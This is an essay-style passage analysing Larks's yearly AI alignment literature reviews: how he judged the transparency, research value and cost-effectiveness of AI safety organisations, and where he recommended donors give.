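Larks held the LTFF to a similar standard, though the fund had no dangerous research to protect. In 2019 he had praised one of its managers, Oliver Habryka, for his long, candid explanations of individual grants. In 2020 the fund gave about 3% of the year's total to a PhD student it did not name. Larks was fairly confident that this was a decent grant, because the fund had described its purpose and brought in an extra outside reviewer. He understood why somebody might want privacy when "begging for money from weird people for a weird purpose", but he worried that donors could not check such grants. In 2021 the fund began letting anyone apply for anonymity.

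He was more concerned about what looked like carelessness. On 20 December 2021 the fund's website listed no grant rounds after April, although there had been two. The total for payouts "to date" was about eight months old and left out 55 grants worth about $3.5 million, most of what the fund had given that year. The website also omitted the fund's several temporary managers. Larks had forgiven earlier errors because volunteers ran the fund, but its managers could now be paid and it had promised to do better. He thought donors had much less accurate information than in previous years.

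Even so, he chose to give to the fund that year. He could see most of what it paid for and estimated that 85% of the money had gone to grants he would have made himself, whereas he could see almost nothing of MIRI's research. The fund had also shown him drafts about its recent activities, and he thought all donors should see them. This made him roughly the kind of insider he had once imagined MIRI's major donors could be, able to vouch for the work to everyone else.

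FHI told donors even less about its finances. In 2021 Larks reported that Oxford University had apparently banned FHI from raising money, so it could not share financial information. FHI expected to resume fundraising in the new year. It had not told him who had joined or left, and he did not know the reason for the ban. He said this made it very difficult to investigate FHI properly. He was right to treat this as a serious gap. The university closed FHI in April 2024, and FHI's final statement traced its decline to the philosophy faculty's 2020 freeze on fundraising and hiring. A donor in 2021 might have thought the ban was a temporary administrative problem.

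### The reviewer's own secrets

Larks used to be strict about conflicts of interest and criticised others for being lax. In 2018 he listed the organisations where he had friends, and said he had once applied for a job at FHI and had never been romantically involved with anyone who had worked at the groups he reviewed. In 2019 he declined to assess two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because he had conflicts with both. In 2020 he disclosed that his wife had done contract work for Open Philanthropy.

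In 2021 Larks wrote that he now had many conflicts of interest and that another ethical constraint prevented him from disclosing all of them individually, so readers should assume he might have a conflict with any organisation in the review. A commenter objected that if everything counts as a conflict then nothing does, and proposed that he label his conflict with each organisation as none, mild, or moderate or strong. Larks agreed that this would be much more useful and said he had written essentially the same thing in an earlier draft, but that the constraint made it difficult to reveal even whether he had a conflict with a particular group.

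This put his readers in a position like his own with MIRI, where they had to accept that he had a good reason for secrecy without hearing it. They were still better off than MIRI's donors, because he wasn't asking them for money and they could read the papers he discussed to see whether his criticisms were fair. But they couldn't check how he weighed one organisation against another, which a conflict of interest could have influenced.

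## Which research Larks thought worth funding

Even when Larks could read an organisation's research, he still had to decide what it was worth. He thought of AI safety as a race. Researchers have to solve the safety problems before somebody builds a dangerous general AI, so a paper can help by speeding up safety work or do harm by speeding up capabilities. He drew several conclusions from this:

- Safety research is worth less if it also makes AI systems more powerful.
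- Capabilities research is worth more if it steers later researchers towards kinds of AI that are easier to make safe.
- Donors should not pay for safety results that companies will produce anyway while building something they can sell.
- Work on present-day AI deserves support only if it bears directly on general AI.

He could therefore praise research that had no safety motive. In 2019 Arthur Szlam and colleagues proposed building an assistant for players of the video game *Minecraft*. The assistant would have to infer what players wanted based on their typed requests. Larks hoped the project would get ordinary researchers to work on a small version of the alignment problem.

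### MIRI's mathematics and CHAI's machine learning

Agent foundations, MIRI's name for its mathematical research, does well on these tests. Larks's favourite example was *Logical Induction* (2016), on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices of contracts that pay out if the statements are true. It requires that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, and a surprising number of other sensible properties follow. Larks thought hardly anyone outside MIRI would have done work like this, even among people worried about AI.

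Larks was unsure whether MIRI's work would matter. In 2016 he wrote that general AI might quite likely arrive by a route that made MIRI's plan unworkable, for example if building it only required adding enough layers to a neural network. He was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, but thought MIRI's would be more vital if MIRI was right. In effect he was multiplying three factors: the chance that the work is relevant, how much it helps if it is, and the chance that nobody else would do it. MIRI did badly on the first and very well on the other two. Larks never put figures on any of them, and a reader who thought the chance of relevance was 2% rather than 20% would have had good reason to give elsewhere.

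Researchers working on current machine learning can test their ideas quickly, and their results may carry over if general AI develops from present methods, but other people are more likely to do this work anyway. Reasoning directly about superintelligence, by contrast, requires "much more faith in theoretical arguments, unmoored from empirical verification". In 2018 Larks suggested CHAI to readers who preferred machine learning and MIRI to those who preferred theory, and said he did not know how to weigh one against the other.

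Theoretical and experimental work sometimes help each other. A woman who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a machine which allows for every kind of irrationality cannot infer what a person wants from behaviour alone, even if it favours the simplest explanation. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues at CHAI tried to learn people's biases and goals together in small simulated worlds, which worked fairly well once they assumed that people act close to optimally. Larks called both papers excellent. The proof identified an obstacle that experiments alone might have missed, and Shah's group found a plausible way round it, at least in a toy setting.

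### Strategy research

Larks found strategy research (non-technical writing on how AI may develop and what to do about it) helpful in earlier years, but by 2018 fewer of these papers changed his mind. He later added that people interested in AI safety tend to write them anyway, so donors need not pay for them. He also noticed in 2016 that a new theorem adds to the old ones, while a new overview of the field often replaces the last one. He made an exception for arguments about which technical approach is most promising.

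He still praised strategy papers that told him something new. In 2019 he called Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* excellent. In Aschenbrenner's model, people care less about extra consumption as they get richer, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth can reduce total risk by getting humanity through a dangerous period sooner, if safety spending eventually outpaces the danger.

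In the same review Larks admitted that, as a non-expert, he found "wordy" papers much easier to understand and evaluate, although he thought technical ones were much more valuable. In 2018, for example, he criticised the method of a GCRI paper that compared the views of Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on the dangers of AI. Baum and colleagues turned each man's views into probabilities, then chose how likely each man was to be right. Larks pointed out that this more or less guaranteed an answer that matched what they already believed. But when he reviewed a 2016 paper by Vanessa Kosoy on probabilities for mathematical statements, he could say only that the work seemed impressive and that he hadn't really understood it. He considered mathematical papers a credible signal of quality, which is reasonable, but he needed such a signal for papers like Kosoy's because he couldn't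 check the work himself.

Alex Flint, who had helped check the first two reviews, agreed about strategy in *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*. He seldom learned much from strategy papers but quite often did from technical ones. He still thought some early strategy work by Bostrom and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been extremely useful. One commenter disagreed, arguing that strategy research can give a view of the whole field that is hard to get while working on one part of it.

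### Near-term issues

Larks was sceptical of attempts to connect existential risk with near-term issues. He expected accidents with self-driving cars to be local tragedies, and thought the companies had good reasons to prevent them. But in 2019 an article convinced him that Uber had been grossly negligent when its test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Uber's incentives had evidently not been enough to prevent this, though the harm was local, as he had expected.

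Larks thought fears that AI would cause unemployment were exaggerated because new technology creates jobs as well as destroying them. An AI that could do nearly every job would be close to a general AI, and people would then have to worry about survival first. He thought that if they solved alignment well enough to survive, they would probably have solved unemployment too. This argument leaves out a period, possibly a long one, in which AI replaces many workers but not most of them.

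He also opposed a basic income as the remedy. The economist Robin Hanson described a future in which computers run vast numbers of copied human minds. If every mind got an equal share of the world's wealth, each human's share would buy only a little computer time, so Larks thought humans would be safer with strong property rights. But he defined a basic income as a payment to all citizens, so his argument works only if the copies become citizens.

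Larks was harshest about concerns about bias. He wrote in 2018 that most people who complained about bias were annoyed that a system had learned from the data and not from their own moral views. In 2019 he called such concerns essentially political, though he saw some connection with teaching machines human values.

The dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, partly supports him. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black people as higher-risk about twice as often as white people. Its makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. Researchers then proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic score can satisfy both standards. Choosing between the standards is a political question, but people of any politics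 would have to deal with the conflict because it is mathematical.

A commenter on the 2018 review thought it inappropriate to dismiss bias completely. Another reader asked whether anybody had a rough estimate showing that the problem was large and tractable enough for EA to investigate, and pointed out that technology companies and the media already gave it plenty of attention. The first commenter replied that EA didn't necessarily need to work on bias, but that Larks seemed to be claiming it wasn't a problem at all. The complaint was fair, because Larks didn't need to go that far. A donor who thinks enough people are already working on bias has a good reason to give elsewhere, even if bias is a real problem.

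Larks doubted that work on near-term issues would earn the field credibility for later, as some people hoped. His reason was that people tend to stop calling a task AI once a computer can do it. In a later review he added that this work might attract grifters.

### Weak papers and the growth of the field

Larks also worried about the weak papers that the field's new respectability had brought in. He thought they might use up scarce funding, and that enough of them might damage the field's reputation and put off good researchers. He thought academic peer review was extremely bad at stopping them. He understood why most scientists ignore bad work, since ignoring it takes little effort and annoys nobody. But he could think of two cases in which EA members had openly criticised an organisation for poor work, Intentional Insights and Animal Charity Evaluators, and in hindsight he thought the critics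 had been right both times. Even so, he mostly stayed silent about bad work himself.

Flint objected more fundamentally, calling the research flywheel "completely wrong". He argued that, by default, adding people and papers makes deep work harder, just as important work gets harder in a company as it hires and reliable software gets harder to write as a program grows. He said most people cannot ignore the mess building up around them. Flint accepted that the field had to grow, but wanted it to grow slowly and aim for depth, meaning work that improves our understanding of how to build beneficial AI. He conceded that depth is hard to recognise even years later.

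A commenter thought Flint exaggerated the noise. Somebody at MIRI had told her that he hardly read other people's work, and she thought the pressure to publish kept academics from deep work more than noise did. She also distinguished newcomers who care about the mission from those who come because the subject is cool, who might take over the field. Flint replied that he was glad to help anyone who wanted to contribute, but that he worried about attracting people with prestige.

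Neither of them had data, but Larks's complaints suggest that prestige had brought in many people whose work he did not value. This is a problem for the flywheel, because prestige is supposed to help drive it. Publicly criticising bad papers would have been one way to correct this, but Larks had decided against it.

### The Bay Area

From 2018 Larks had a mild preference for groups outside the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field was based. He called the area extremely expensive and politically and socially dysfunctional. He had read a series of stories about abuse there, and was struck by how many things he considered abhorrent appeared in them only as background. He also thought many funders were biased towards projects near them.

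When the 2021 review appeared on LessWrong, a commenter argued that there was now enough evidence to test this preference, for example by comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind in London, or CHAI with Oxford. The commenter added that no other region comes close to the Bay Area's record of producing technology companies. Larks doubted that so few organisations could settle the matter. He also thought the test would be of little use, because a donor who has read an organisation's papers learns almost nothing more about their quality from its location. He thought location matters only for things a donor can't observe directly. The commenter mostly agreed.

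Larks's reply makes the preference sound very weak, and he believed he had supported more groups inside the Bay Area than outside it. The preference seems to reflect a worry about the local culture, which a donor cannot judge by reading papers.

### Where the money went

Decoded, the conclusions of the six reviews give these decisions:

| Year | Decision | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI and FHI, with more to MIRI; less to GCRI | MIRI's work was the hardest to replace and FHI's the more likely to be useful; GCRI was very cheap |
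| 2017 | MIRI and GCRI; much less to AI Impacts, a small forecasting group | FHI had opted out and CHAI did not need money; GCRI produced a lot on about $117,000 |
| 2018 | CHAI and GCRI | CHAI's work was good and plentiful; GCRI produced more per dollar than CSER |
| 2019 | CHAI, Ought and the LTFF | Few other technical groups needed money; the LTFF could reach small projects |
| 2020 | MIRI refused again | Much of the best work was at large groups that did not need donors |
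| 2021 | The LTFF, with BERI probably second | Larks agreed with most of the LTFF's grants |

Larks stopped choosing MIRI after 2017 because of its secrecy, and passed over FHI in 2018 partly because it had to fund a researcher's entire contract in advance, which made each new post expensive for donors. Moving to the LTFF suited a small donor who could no longer find many good organisations short of money. Even so, Larks complained in 2019 that the fund had given more than a quarter of its money to major organisations, which donors could assess for themselves.

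Several of the groups Larks judged replied. CSER's director explained in 2018 that most of its researchers had arrived in mid-2016, finished their first papers during 2017 and then sent them to journals. He therefore thought 2018 was a better guide to CSER's normal pace, and he expected more in 2019. He had also spent much of 2016 and 2017 setting up another Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Larks had already allowed for some delay, and slow journals can hardly explain the gap between CSER's budget of about $1 million and the roughly $140,000 GCRI had spent.

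CSER could have made a better case on quality. Adam Gleave, who had won a donor lottery (a pool in which one donor, drawn at random, decides where all the money goes), gave some of the money to GCRI but advised it to publish less, at higher quality. GCRI hoped to grow to about $500,000 a year and employ its main staff full time. Larks thought this was a fairly safe way to expand, though he feared that small groups often become less productive as they grow. In 2019 GCRI spent $250,000 and published less, despite a second full-time employee. It attributed the drop partly to timing and partly to a new emphasis on quality.

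Larks objected to the ethics of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which studied how to prevent vast amounts of future suffering. He called negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, "an absurd and potentially dangerous doctrine". Someone who holds this view might welcome extinction, since a world with nobody in it contains no suffering. Kaj Sotala of FRI replied that its staff held a range of views that give priority to suffering, and that many of them rejected the extreme view Larks had criticized. FRI had published reasons why people with such views should cooperate with others and might want to reduce existential risk, and it discouraged its supporters from acting rashly on their own. In 2019 Larks still thought the ethics quite misguided but wrote that FRI seemed to have approached the subject thoughtfully.

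Ought, a San Francisco non-profit, studied how to break hard questions into simpler steps that people can check. By 2021 it was building Elicit, a tool that helps researchers find and read papers, and one of its founders explained on LessWrong how this related to alignment. Developers can train an AI end to end or have it work through smaller subtasks. The founder thought the second method might be safer, but it would help only if it could compete with the first, and Elicit was a way to test whether it could. He also wanted AI to help people work out what is true, including in AI policy, as fast as it helped them persuade each other. By Larks's own tests, Ought's work is harder to justify funding than MIRI's mathematics, because a good research assistant also helps capabilities researchers and other companies had good reason to build one.

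### What became of the bets

Ought turned Elicit into a separate company in 2023, and both Google and OpenAI have since released AI systems that search the literature and write reports. Developers found that they could make models much better at reasoning by rewarding correct final answers, without having people check each step. Elicit became a useful product, but the industry did not adopt the training method that Ought had hoped to show would work.

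*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which Larks thought was possibly the best paper of 2017, had far more influence. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to choose the better of two short clips of an AI's behaviour, trained a second model to predict these choices, and used its predictions as the AI's reward. OpenAI later used the same basic method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The method made models more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers, but it also made them much easier to sell, which drew enormous investment into capabilities. Christiano still thought in 2023 that the work had been worth doing. Larks's tests conflict here, and he could hardly have known in 2017 how large either effect would be.

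Larks had warned that bigger neural networks would make MIRI's plan unworkable, and developers took roughly that route. In 2024 MIRI's agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, lead author of *Logical Induction*, left to continue as independent researchers. The large AI companies did not take over the work, so Larks seems to have been right that it was hard to replace.
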